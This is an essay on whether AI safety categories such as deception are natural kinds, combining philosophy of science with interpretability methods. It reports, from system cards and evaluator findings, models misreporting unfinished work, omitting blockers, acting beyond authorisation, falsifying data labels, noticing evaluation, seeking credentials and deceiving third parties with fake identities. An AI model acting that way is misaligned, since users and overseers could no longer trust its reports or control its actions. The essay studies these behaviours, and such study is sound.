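# Whether deception, power-seeking, refusal and other AI safety categories can be natural kinds

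## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

AI safety researchers sort the behavior of AI systems into categories. Some of the names, such as deception and power-seeking, come from ordinary talk about people. Others come from company rules, such as the list of requests a chatbot must refuse. Philosophers of science call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects how things are in the world, so that studying some members shows what to expect of the rest. Gold is a standard example, because a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the next. Whether AI safety categories work like this matters in practice, because developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet, so they test it in a few and draw conclusions about the others.

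OpenAI made a decision of this sort on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests had not accurately disclosed what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users about its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* lists deception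 separately from "scope authorization", meaning the model's tendency to continue a task without asking permission. Deception was therefore one of at least two reasons for the decision, but how much it mattered is unknown.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the predecessor, shows more clearly what OpenAI measures under that word. One evaluation uses coding tasks chosen because they are likely to elicit misreporting, and counts misleading claims in the final message about work the model never finished, checks it never ran or tools it never had. Another gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, removes the search tool, and counts how often the final message fails to mention that the tool was missing. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had about four times GPT-6 Astra's rate of misrepresentation on the coding tasks and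 about ten times its failure rate on the search task.

Suppose that a later model does worse on the coding test. This result is evidence about how the same model would summarise a contract only if its misreporting about code shares something with its misreporting about contracts, so that a rise in one tends to come with a rise in the other. A category is called projectible if observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones. Deception might not be projectible. A model might close its coding sessions with "all tests pass" because many sessions in its training text close that way, and this habit would have no bearing on contracts. OpenAI projects from deception to behaviour that need not be deceptive at all, since it treats deception of users as a "plausible proxy" for a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations.

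The predecessor's results give this mixed support. Both deception measures were lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, as they should be if deception is a unit. But when OpenAI re-ran 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation with each model, flags for taking data out of the system and for gaming the measure of success fell along with those for deception, while flags for searching for credentials rose. A fall across most kinds of misbehaviour is weak evidence that deception in particular is a unit.

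Two outside groups found effects that a single deception score would have hidden. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, though the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The falsification did not carry over to a nearly identical task with extra text in the prompt. Apollo put little weight on the low rates because Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the effort setting. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking challenges, where its actions included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often reasoned that the setting might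 be simulated, so the result may not transfer to real networks. It does show that good scores for honesty towards the user who set the task don't establish how a model will treat third parties.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this fault. One way of misleading users worsened while most scores held steady, which makes it harder to justify measuring a model's honesty with a single number.

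### Two sorts of category

Deception and power-seeking are folk-psychological categories. They come from everyday talk about minds, and people applied them to one another long before language models existed. No one can settle by decree what counts as deception or power-seeking. For example, a person can call an act deceptive, then learn more about it and conclude that they were wrong.

A policy-defined category is one whose boundary a developer or regulator writes down. Disallowed responses are an example. For its hardest chat tests, OpenAI reports the share of replies that its safety policies do not disallow. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, covering sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, age-restricted goods and other topics. The same words typed by a fifteen-year-old and by a forty-year-old can therefore belong in different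 classes. The boundary can also change when the policy does, unlike the boundary of a chemical kind such as gold. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, and it warns readers against comparing scores across system cards, partly because the policies behind them change.

In practice the two sorts mix, because scoring deception requires a written rule for what counts. OpenAI's coding test counts false claims, whereas its search test can count mere silence, and ordinary speakers might call only one of those deception. A score with a folk-psychological name therefore also depends on a written rule, which may be narrower or wider than the word's ordinary meaning.

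### Three questions about a category

The question of whether deception is "real" in a language model can mean several things. It can be about grouping, which is whether the behaviours called deception have enough in common that findings about some hold for the rest. Researchers can study this from outputs alone. It can also be about representation, which is whether anything inside the model represents the category, or about mechanism, which is whether one process in the model produces all these behaviours or several processes produce different ones.

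Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a usable definition of representation. A part of a model represents a concept if the part becomes active when the model processes instances of the concept, and if removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A part that activates for every lie but has no effect on what the model does would meet only the first condition.

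The answers can differ. Freiesleben cites an image classifier that can learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Wolves are a good grouping, since a zoologist can learn about one wolf by studying another. But the classifier may contain only something that tracks snow, in which case it will appear to recognize wolves until someone shows it one on grass.

A model could represent a set of behaviors as one class even if no single mechanism produces them. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes falsely reports success because such messages usually end that way, and sometimes because it reasoned that admitting failure would earn a lower grade. In both cases, some layer of the model might still represent that the message does not match the log of what happened. Whether false reports form a good grouping would still be an open question, which a developer could investigate by training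 away one of the two mechanisms and seeing what happens to the other.

One mechanism can also produce behaviour in more than one category. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to finish the task, together with a loose reading of what the user has permitted. It says this leads models to get round restrictions, take careless destructive actions or write deceptive reports. If that is right, the projectible category may be overeagerness, with some deception as a symptom. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra fit this idea, since Digital Trends also relays that the model had become better at seeing tasks through. But OpenAI inferred its account from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and nobody has traced the process in the network.

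### What researchers can measure inside a model

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, transforms the total and passes it on. The model takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that should reduce it.

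In pretraining, developers use this procedure on an enormous body of text to train a network only to predict what comes next. No one needs to label the lies in the text, but human writing is full of liars and people who see through them, so a network that predicts it well may come to track lying. Or it may make the same predictions some other way, as the husky classifier did. Freiesleben concludes from the evidence that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses.

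Safety training mostly comes after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of the conduct they want and use reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever the model did in attempts that scored well. OpenAI describes teaching GPT-6 Astra its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave, through a large and varied set of examples. A company's own rules can affect the weights mainly at this stage, whereas folk-psychological categories could already affect them throughout pretraining.

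Researchers with access to a network can read every weight and intermediate number in it, but this does not by itself explain how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who can see and move every particle but still cannot explain the weather. They also distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one whose steps match the model's, layer by layer. Only the second kind can settle the question about mechanism.

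Such work uses activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at one layer for each piece of text. A list of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text varies. The simplest way to find a direction for lying is to run the model on many honest statements and many lies, average the activations for each group, and subtract the honest average from the lie average. If each list had only two numbers, averages of (2, 5) for lies and (2, 1) for honest statements would give a difference of (0, 4), so the direction would run along the second dimension. The weakness of this method is that the difference also captures other ways the groups differ, such as length if the lies happen to be longer.

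Given one direction for lying and another for flattery, cosine similarity measures how closely they align. The formula divides their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for two at a right angle and −1 for two opposite ones. In a space of many dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to a right angle. For example, the cosine between a random direction of length 1 and the first axis of the space is the direction's first entry. Because the direction is random, the squares of its 3,584 entries all have the same average, and they add up to 1, so that average is 1/3,584. The typical size of an entry is the square root of that, about 0.017.

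A cosine of 0.5 is therefore about thirty times what chance would typically give, so the two directions are related. They still differ considerably, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and only a quarter (0.5 squared) of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The comparison with chance also makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because real activations are concentrated in part of the space and prompts in a similar format make directions more alike. A fairer baseline is the cosine with a direction for some unrelated property, found with the same sort of prompts.

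A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, usually by computing a weighted sum of them. The probe gives each case a score, and researchers commonly measure its quality by the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest statements score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A revealing test is to train a probe on one type of deception and measure its AUC on another. A high AUC on the second type suggests that the model encodes something common to both, though this may be an accidental feature that the examples share.

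Probes provide evidence only about Freiesleben's condition about activity. To test the condition about the concept's role, researchers change the model's activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. They can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. If removing the lying direction stops a model from lying but leaves its other abilities intact, the direction probably played a part in the lies. Successful steering alone is weaker evidence, because adding a large enough multiple of a direction can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering.

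All of these methods start from a category the researcher already has in mind, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as closely as possible by combining a few features from a large set, perhaps a few dozen out of tens of thousands. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label. Deception might match one feature, forty, or none. The number depends partly on the size of the set the researcher chose, because a larger set often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones.

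## What makes a category a natural kind

"Water" and "gold" are projectible categories, which means that what we learn from some members can be expected to hold for others. For example, the boiling point of one pure sample of water at sea level is also the boiling point of the next. "Things in this room" is just as clear a category, since anyone can tell what belongs to it, but it isn't projectible. Someone who finds that one thing in the room is made of oak can't infer that the thing beside it is too.

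Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* defines projectibility as a relation between two predicates. P is projectible relative to Q if a person can legitimately infer "x is Q" from "x is P" by induction. For example, a chemist who knows that something is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin. Knowing that something has a mass of one kilogram supports only trivial inferences, such as that its mass is below two kilograms.

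Projectibility is a relation between a category and a property, so a category can be projectible for one property and useless for another. Knowing that an animal is a horse helps a vet predict how it will digest hay, but not what colour it will be. Whether deception is projectible therefore depends on which property is meant. Deception in coding reports might be a good predictor of deception in contract summaries without helping to predict which training method would reduce either.

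Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, finds the core of an explanation for why some categories support inference and others don't in the work of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Suppose that a substance's hidden structure produces the properties people observe. If every sample so far has dissolved in acid because of its structure, that is a reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if its structure is similar. If people drew the category's boundary arbitrarily, they have no reason to think it is. For example, two different minerals are called jade, so a jeweller who measures the density of one piece may be wrong to expect the same density in the next.

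Observed cases can't establish projectibility on their own. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Safety testing raises a less artificial version of this problem. Every honest answer in a test fits both "this model is honest" and "this model is honest during tests", and more honest answers in tests won't show which is true. Boyd concludes that judgements of projectibility always depend on what people already know about the world, and that new findings can overturn them.

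Philosophers disagree about what a category needs to support such inferences, and a disease is useful for comparing their accounts. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attach to myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres. They damage it and attract more immune cells, which damage it further. Plaques form where the myelin was, and signals travel badly along the nerve. De Canson shows in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* how much follows from this process. Patients lose vision if plaques form on the optic nerve, scans show lesions in the brain or spinal cord, drugs that dampen the immune system help many patients, and disability tends to increase over time. By contrast, doctors diagnose "fever of unknown origin" when they have ruled out the explanations they know, so its cases share a symptom but may have nothing else in common.

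### Essentialism

For several decades the most common view among philosophers was that each natural kind has an essence. Khalidi lists four conditions on essential properties, roughly in order of their importance to essentialists. The properties are necessary and sufficient for membership, so every member has them and nothing else does. They belong to the kind in every possible circumstance, so nothing could be a member without them. They are intrinsic, meaning that a thing has them independently of its relations to other things. Finally, they are properties of a thing's microscopic structure.

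Electrons meet these conditions well, since everything with a certain mass, charge and spin is an electron and nothing else is. Multiple sclerosis is a harder case because no set of symptoms is necessary and sufficient. One patient loses vision and another loses bladder control. An essentialist could answer that the essence is the immune attack on myelin, which every patient has. But suppose doctors met a patient with the usual plaques and symptoms and no immune attack. They could call this a new form of multiple sclerosis or a different disease that resembles it, and they would treat the patient the same way in either case. Khalidi makes this point about physics, where it seems not to matter whether a scientist imagines protons with a negative charge or a different particle that resembles a proton in everything but charge. It is hard to see what evidence could show that a property is essential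 in this strong sense.

Essentialism also excludes most of what scientists classify. Members of a biological species may share no set of properties that other organisms lack, and some essentialists accept that species are therefore not natural kinds. Deception would not qualify either, because whether a statement deceives depends on its relation to an audience, which is not an intrinsic property. A strict essentialist could reject deception as a kind without studying any models, so essentialism is little help in deciding which safety categories to trust.

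### Homeostatic property clusters

Boyd developed an account that fits species and diseases better. He called it the homeostatic property cluster (HPC) theory, by analogy with homeostasis, the way a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. The conditions run as follows:

1. A family of properties tends to occur together, though a member may lack some of them.
2. The clustering has a cause. Either the presence of some of the properties favours the presence of the others, or underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both.
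3. The properties and the mechanisms together define the kind. Which of them count, and how much, is something that researchers have to discover.
4. Where some properties are missing or some mechanisms are not working, there may be no fact about whether a case belongs.
5. Removing this vagueness by decree would make the category less useful to science.

Boyd's main example of the fifth condition is the biological species. New species evolve through populations that are intermediate between the parent species and the new one. A taxonomist who forced each of these populations into one species or the other would hide the process that produces species.

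Multiple sclerosis meets the conditions. Its symptoms, scan results, response to drugs and usual course form a loose cluster, and damage to myelin explains why they go together. Nobody yet understands how that damage leads to fatigue, which many patients find the most disabling symptom. Multiple sclerosis still qualifies, because the account requires that a mechanism exist, even if doctors haven't found all of it. Fever of unknown origin fails the first condition, as does a made-up disease consisting of every case of multiple sclerosis and every case of heart disease.

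For Boyd, a category has to fit causes in the world only to the extent that people use it for prediction and explanation. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain little convention, while the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely arbitrary because nobody makes discoveries about fish forks. Many categories, such as legal marriage, are a mixture of the two. The same distinction can help with safety categories that began as a company's list. A developer who uses the list only to decide which replies to block can draw the line anywhere, but one who uses it to predict how a model will treat requests outside the test set needs a line that matches something in the model.

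Two philosophers quoted in *NK≠HPC* wrote in 2010 that their field was as close to consensus on the theory as philosophers ever get. In the same paper, Magnus argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's own account. One difference that is important for this report is that most writers assume an underlying mechanism must hold the cluster together, whereas Boyd's second condition also allows properties that simply reinforce one another.

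### Accounts without a required mechanism

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that the emphasis on mechanisms is a mistake. A water molecule's structure explains the properties of water, but a structure is not a mechanism, because its parts don't have to do anything. An up quark always has the same spin, charge and mass, and physicists don't derive any of these from the others or from anything more basic. Yet water and up quarks are among the best examples of natural kinds. Slater concludes that philosophers should require only the stability that mechanisms were supposed to provide. In a stable cluster, the properties occur together reliably enough that a person who finds some of them can expect others.

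On Slater's account, multiple sclerosis was a good kind when nineteenth-century doctors first described it, long before anyone knew about T cells. Those doctors could recognise the disease and predict its course from earlier patients, but they could not have predicted the effect of a drug that blocks T cells, because none of their patients had taken one. In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Onishi and Serpico (2021) object to Slater's account on these grounds, arguing that some scientific inferences make sense only if the scientist considers the process that underlies the cluster.

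Khalidi proposed in 2018 that natural kinds are highly connected nodes in causal networks. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, a kind is a point from which many arrows lead. In multiple sclerosis, that point is the loss of myelin, which causes vision loss, lesions on scans, bladder trouble and growing disability. Fever of unknown origin has many possible causes, including infections and cancers, but few effects that all the patients share. Khalidi's account requires causes but not mechanisms, meaning systems of interacting parts, so it covers water as well as diseases.

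Onishi and Serpico think the diagrams give researchers new choices to make when classifying, such as which variables to include. A diagram with one point for "nerve damage" might suggest a single disease, while a diagram with a separate point for each type of damage might suggest several.

In *Scientific Kinds* (2015), Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon start from how scientists classify. They object that the HPC theory leaves out many categories that successful sciences use, including functional kinds, whose members are grouped by what they do. They assess classificatory programmes, each of which consists of a classification, the principles by which scientists sort things into it, and the aims that justify those principles. A programme identifies natural kinds if its sorting principles serve its aims, evidence can count against it, and it makes progress over time. Neurologists who sort patients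 by myelin damage to choose treatments have such a programme, provided that the sorting improves treatment and that they would revise it if it stopped doing so. This standard is demanding for AI safety, where developers have used many of their categories for only a few years and have had little time to show progress.

John Dupré's position, which he calls promiscuous realism, is the most permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains it with lilies. Gardeners count calla lilies and many other plants as lilies, though botanists place them outside the genus *Lilium*. Dupré holds that the two groupings are equally legitimate, because the world contains countless real similarities and people with different interests pick out different ones. He therefore rejects the idea that kinds must form a hierarchy in which two kinds overlap only if one contains the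 other. For example, a neurologist may group multiple sclerosis with other diseases of myelin, while an immunologist may group it with other diseases that T cells cause. On Dupré's view both groups are real, even though each contains diseases that the other lacks.

### Craver's argument

Dupré welcomes the role of human interests in classification, but for the HPC theory it was supposed to be limited. The philosopher Ian Hacking had written that what puts things into a loose family is "not nature but people in concert", and Boyd's causal account of clusters was an answer to him. If mechanisms hold the properties together, then mechanisms should also set the boundaries. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) attacks this answer. The argument has five steps:

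1. On the HPC view, a mechanism explains why a kind's properties cluster, so the boundaries of kinds should follow the boundaries of mechanisms.
2. Scientists should therefore split a category if they find that two mechanisms produce its cluster, and lump two categories together if they find that one mechanism produces both.
3. This yields objective categories only if there is an objective way to tell which mechanism matters, where it begins and ends, and when two mechanisms are of the same type.
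4. The purposes of the people who classify play an unavoidable part in settling those questions.
5. Their purposes therefore help to settle what the kinds are, and the HPC view can't act as a neutral judge when scientists disagree about a classification.

Examples from medicine make the second step easy to accept. Doctors would have good reason to split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two mechanisms, and to treat major and minor depression as one disorder if they turned out to share a single mechanism. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which Craver supports in three ways.

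There may be several candidates for the mechanism that matters. In his medical examples, which Onishi and Serpico report, different causal histories can lead to the same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection. In late syphilis, one original cause can lead to different processes, and so to different symptoms, depending on the circumstances. A doctor has reason to classify a disease by its original cause when trying to prevent it, and by the process now at work in the patient when trying to treat it.

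Mechanisms also lack obvious boundaries. The account of multiple sclerosis above began with T cells attaching to myelin and ended with weak nerve signals. It could have begun with whatever triggers the T cells and ended with bladder contractions.

Whether two mechanisms are the same depends on how much detail the description includes. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, certain immune cells repair part of the damaged myelin, and symptoms partly go away during the repair. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens and symptoms never improve. If we describe the mechanism only as an immune attack on myelin, the two forms count as one disease, but if we also include repair, they count as two.

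The same choice arises for language models. The coding assistant discussed earlier falsely reports success, sometimes because it copies typical endings and sometimes to avoid a lower grade. Described in detail, these are two mechanisms, so on the HPC view deception about completed work should be split into two categories. But a researcher could also describe them as one mechanism, since in both cases training made claims of success more likely whether or not they were true. The category would then not need to be split. Better tools for reading activations would reveal more detail about both processes, but they wouldn't determine how much of that detail should count in classifying them.

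### Replies to Craver

One reply is that a kind can rest on several mechanisms. Boyd writes of "mechanisms" in the plural, and gene exchange, reliable inheritance and shared environmental pressures can all help keep members of a species alike. Finding a second mechanism is therefore not automatically a reason to split the category.

This reply answers the crude version of the splitting rule well, but it works best when the mechanisms act together in each member. If one mechanism produces half the cases and an unrelated one produces the other half, a finding about why the first half occur may not apply to the rest. A training method that removes an assistant's habit of copying typical endings might not affect its reasoning about grades. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of detail. A scientist must choose a cluster before saying that the kind includes all the mechanisms that sustain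 it, and both multiple sclerosis and its relapsing-remitting form are clusters.

De Canson accepts that interests affect the choice of level but denies that this is a problem. Doctors classify a patient as having multiple sclerosis when the subtype doesn't affect what they do, and as having the relapsing-remitting form when it does. Their interests determine which of several nested categories they use, since the subtypes fall under the disease and the disease falls under the wider family of autoimmune diseases. But no interest could make multiple sclerosis and heart disease into one disease, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else. A strict conventionalist, who thinks that nothing in the world limits how people may group things, has to deny this. De Canson seems right that there are limits, but the options are not always nested. The neurologist's and the immunologist's groupings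 overlap without either containing the other, so interests can affect classification somewhat more than de Canson's example suggests.

Khalidi goes further and argues that dependence on interests doesn't make a category conventional. One interest people bring to science is finding out what groupings exist, and pursuing it can reveal real ones. There may also be far more real groupings than anyone could study, in which case convenience affects which ones get names but not which ones exist. Similarly, Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, base kinds largely on discontinuities in how systems behave over time, and add that only some of these discontinuities matter to research or its applications.

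Boyd similarly accepts that classifying things can change them, but only through ordinary causes, so they aren't simply creations of the classifier. If a company defines a class of forbidden requests and trains a model on the definition, the training may change how the model works. Whether it did, and how, is a question of fact about the model, which writing the definition doesn't answer.

In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) finds it reasonable to make human interests central to an account of kinds, but argues that doing so fits conventionalism and is incompatible with traditional realism about kinds. Onishi and Serpico also think that interests can't be eliminated, but they warn against treating every category with some causal basis as equally natural.

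Craver's argument shows that people help to choose the purpose a category serves and its level of detail. Once they have chosen, they can still be wrong about whether findings on some members hold for others. For example, a doctor can choose to ignore the difference between two subtypes of a disease, but that choice doesn't determine whether a drug will work on both. Chakravartty may be right that "realism" is too grand a word for this limit on what people can choose, but the limit is most of what matters to someone who relies on a safety test.

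### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests for a category:

1. Do members share many properties beyond the one that defines the category?
2. Do findings about some members carry over to others?
3. Does a common cause, or a connected set of causes, explain this?
4. Would the boundary stay where it is if people's interests changed?

The accounts differ over which of these a natural kind has to pass.

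| Account | Many shared properties | Findings carry over | Common cause | Boundary independent of interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | Expected, as a result of the essence | Expected | No, an essence is enough | Required |
| Boyd's HPC theory | Required, as a loose cluster | Required | Required | Partly: causes limit the choice of boundary |
| Slater's stable clusters | Required, as a loose cluster | Required | Not required | Not required |
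| Khalidi's causal nodes | Required | Required | Required, but not a mechanism | Required, though interests guide which kinds people name |
| Ereshefsky and Reydon's programmes | Not required | Only if the programme aims at it | Not required | Not required |
| Dupré's promiscuous realism | Some shared properties | Depends on the interest | Not required | Not required |

A category can be a natural kind on one account but not on another, which is why the philosopher Henry Taylor argues that the question of whether something is a natural kind sometimes has no determinate answer. Reporting which tests a category passes is more informative than giving a single verdict.

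Members of a sample can share properties because of how researchers collected them. If one team writes all the examples of deception in a dataset, the examples may share a style that a researcher could mistake for a property of deception. A test of whether findings carry over should therefore use new cases that differ from the old ones in topic, format and origin. It should also specify which property is being predicted, since a category may support predictions about how often a behaviour occurs but not about how to stop it.

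Researchers have to intervene to find out whether cases share a cause. If they alter a suspected cause in some cases and the behaviour also changes in the others, the cases probably depend on something in common. Testing whether a category is independent of interests is more of a thought experiment, in which researchers ask whether two people with different purposes would draw the line in the same place. A doctor choosing a drug and a scientist studying nerves would both separate multiple sclerosis from heart disease, but they might disagree about whether to separate the two forms of multiple sclerosis.

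The carry-over test matters most directly to developers. A category can pass it without anyone knowing the cause, as multiple sclerosis did in the nineteenth century, but predictions from such a category are most reliable for cases like those already studied. A new training method may fall outside those cases, as the T-cell drug would have for doctors at that time, and past cases alone then give little reason to expect the old pattern to hold.

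## Categories defined by what things do

Functional kinds are categories whose members share what they do, whatever they are made of and however they do it. Clocks are an example, because they all keep time, whether they run on a pendulum or a quartz crystal. A fly's eye and a human eye have different structures, but both are organs for seeing. Money is also a functional kind, and people have paid with shells, paper and entries in a bank's records. When different mechanisms perform the same function in different cases, philosophers call the function multiply realised and the mechanisms its realisers.

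Many AI safety categories seem functional. For example, a coding assistant misreports its work when its message doesn't match the facts, whatever process produced the message. On the HPC theory, a scientist who finds two mechanisms behind such a category has a reason to split it. A defender of functional kinds can reply that the mechanisms don't matter as long as the members do the same thing. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether findings about some members also hold for members with different mechanisms.

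"Function" can mean a thing's causal role, which is what it contributes to some larger system, or its selected function, which is the effect for which evolution, a designer or a training process favoured it. The heart's thumping has a causal role in diagnosing disease, but evolution favoured hearts because they pump blood. A broken clock still has the selected function of keeping time, although it no longer plays that causal role.

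Suppose a coding assistant's false claims of success lead users to accept unfinished work. That effect is the claims' causal role, and a researcher can observe it by comparing messages, logs and what users do next. It is also their selected function only if training reinforced such claims because they got unfinished work past a grader. If the assistant learned to imitate how coding sessions usually end, its claims can have the same effect on users without having that selected function. A researcher needs information about the assistant's training to tell these cases apart.

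### Fodor's case for the special sciences

The special sciences are the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that they can have laws about multiply realised kinds. His example was Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If coins with little silver have the same face value as coins with a lot, people spend the low-silver coins and keep the others. Fodor didn't need this law to be true, since any true generalisation in economics would support his argument.

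Every payment is a physical event, but some payments involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills and some the signing of a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would be a huge coincidence if physics had a law about exactly the things on that list. So if Gresham's law is true, economists have found a regularity that nobody could state using only the categories of physics.

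Fodor described the relation between economics and physics as follows. Suppose economists have a law that events of type S1 cause events of type S2. Each S1 event is also a physical event of type P1, P2, P3 or some other type, and a separate physical law leads from each type to some physical event that counts as S2. The economic law then holds even though the physical routes have nothing in common. This also explains why economic laws have exceptions. If one physical route leads to something that isn't S2, the economic law fails in that case, but no physical law does. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalisations about money.

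Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position. Nervous systems may produce the same psychological result by many different neurological means, and a machine might share a psychology with an animal without having neurons.

### The jade problem

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim also started from multiple realisation but drew the opposite conclusion. His main example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, even though every observation fits it.

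Kim added that evidence would be far too easy to get if we could generalize from some members of any category joined by "or" to all the others. Every black raven is also a black member of the category "ravens or swans". If black ravens confirmed that everything in this category is black, they would also confirm that all swans are black, even if nobody had observed a swan.

One objection is that we can describe any kind using "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, for example, but geologists can still generalise about emeralds. Kim replied that the "or" is harmless here because African and other emeralds are alike in the relevant way, and that it causes trouble when it joins things that differ in their underlying nature.

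Kim thought that pain was like jade, a name that covers two different minerals. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. They shouldn't expect the same of Martians whose brains work differently, because the regularity depends on how human brains are wired. Kim's argument relies on the principle that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. If scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, then human pain and Martian pain belong to different kinds. There could be a theory of each, but no general theory of pain. On this view, a science of human psychology is possible only because human brains happen to be similar enough to one another.

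Lawrence Shapiro later turned a closely related argument into a dilemma, which Daniel Weiskopf describes in *The functional unity of special science kinds* using two designs of corkscrew. If the designs differ in the properties that enable them to pull corks, they are two kinds, and findings about one shouldn't carry over to the other. If they don't differ in those properties, they are one kind with a single realiser. Either way, the corkscrews are not one kind with several realisers.

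Kim was right that a shared name is no reason to expect findings to carry over. A developer who has studied a thousand false reports may be like the geologists if one mechanism produced them all. But Kim's argument doesn't show that findings never carry over between things with different mechanisms. Fodor had already asked in 1974 why anyone should believe that they never do, since two things with very different structures still have countless properties in common. Some of these properties might support laws.

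In his 1997 reply to Kim, Fodor thought Kim was in effect asking him to explain why there is anything except physics, which he considered impossible to answer. Loewer (2009) objects that Fodor wavers between a claim about what people can know or explain without the special sciences and a claim about whether the world itself contains laws that are independent of physics. A safety tester could be satisfied with the more modest claim about knowledge. But she would still want some explanation of why a regularity holds across different mechanisms, because without one she can't tell how far to trust it.

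### Why different eyes see the same stripes

Weiskopf's discussion of eyes provides such an explanation. When a dark area shades gradually into a bright one, people see a thin, extra-dark stripe where the shading begins and an extra-bright one where it ends. These stripes, called Mach bands, aren't in the light. Cats and horseshoe crabs perceive them too, although a horseshoe crab's eye is compound, with a tangle of nerve fibres behind it, while a cat's retina has neat layers and many more types of cell.

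The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which each light-sensitive unit weakens the signals of its neighbours. Suppose eight units in a row receive light of 10, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16 and 16, and each one's signal is its own light minus a quarter of each neighbour's. Well inside the dark area, the signal is 10 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 5. The last unit before the shading has one brighter neighbour, so its signal is 10 − 2.5 − 3 = 4.5. Well inside the bright area, the signal is 16 − 4 − 4 = 8. The first unit there has one darker neighbour, so its signal is 16 − 3.5 − 4 = 8.5. This produces an extra-dark stripe at the edge of the dark area and an extra-bright one at the edge of the bright area.

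The arithmetic is the same whether nerve cells or electronic circuits do the subtracting, which is a reason to expect the effect in any system that uses lateral inhibition, including silicon retinas. Other findings don't carry over, such as which chemical the inhibition depends on, which is histamine in the crab and GABA in mammals. A drug that blocks the release of such chemicals would do nothing to a silicon retina, which has none.

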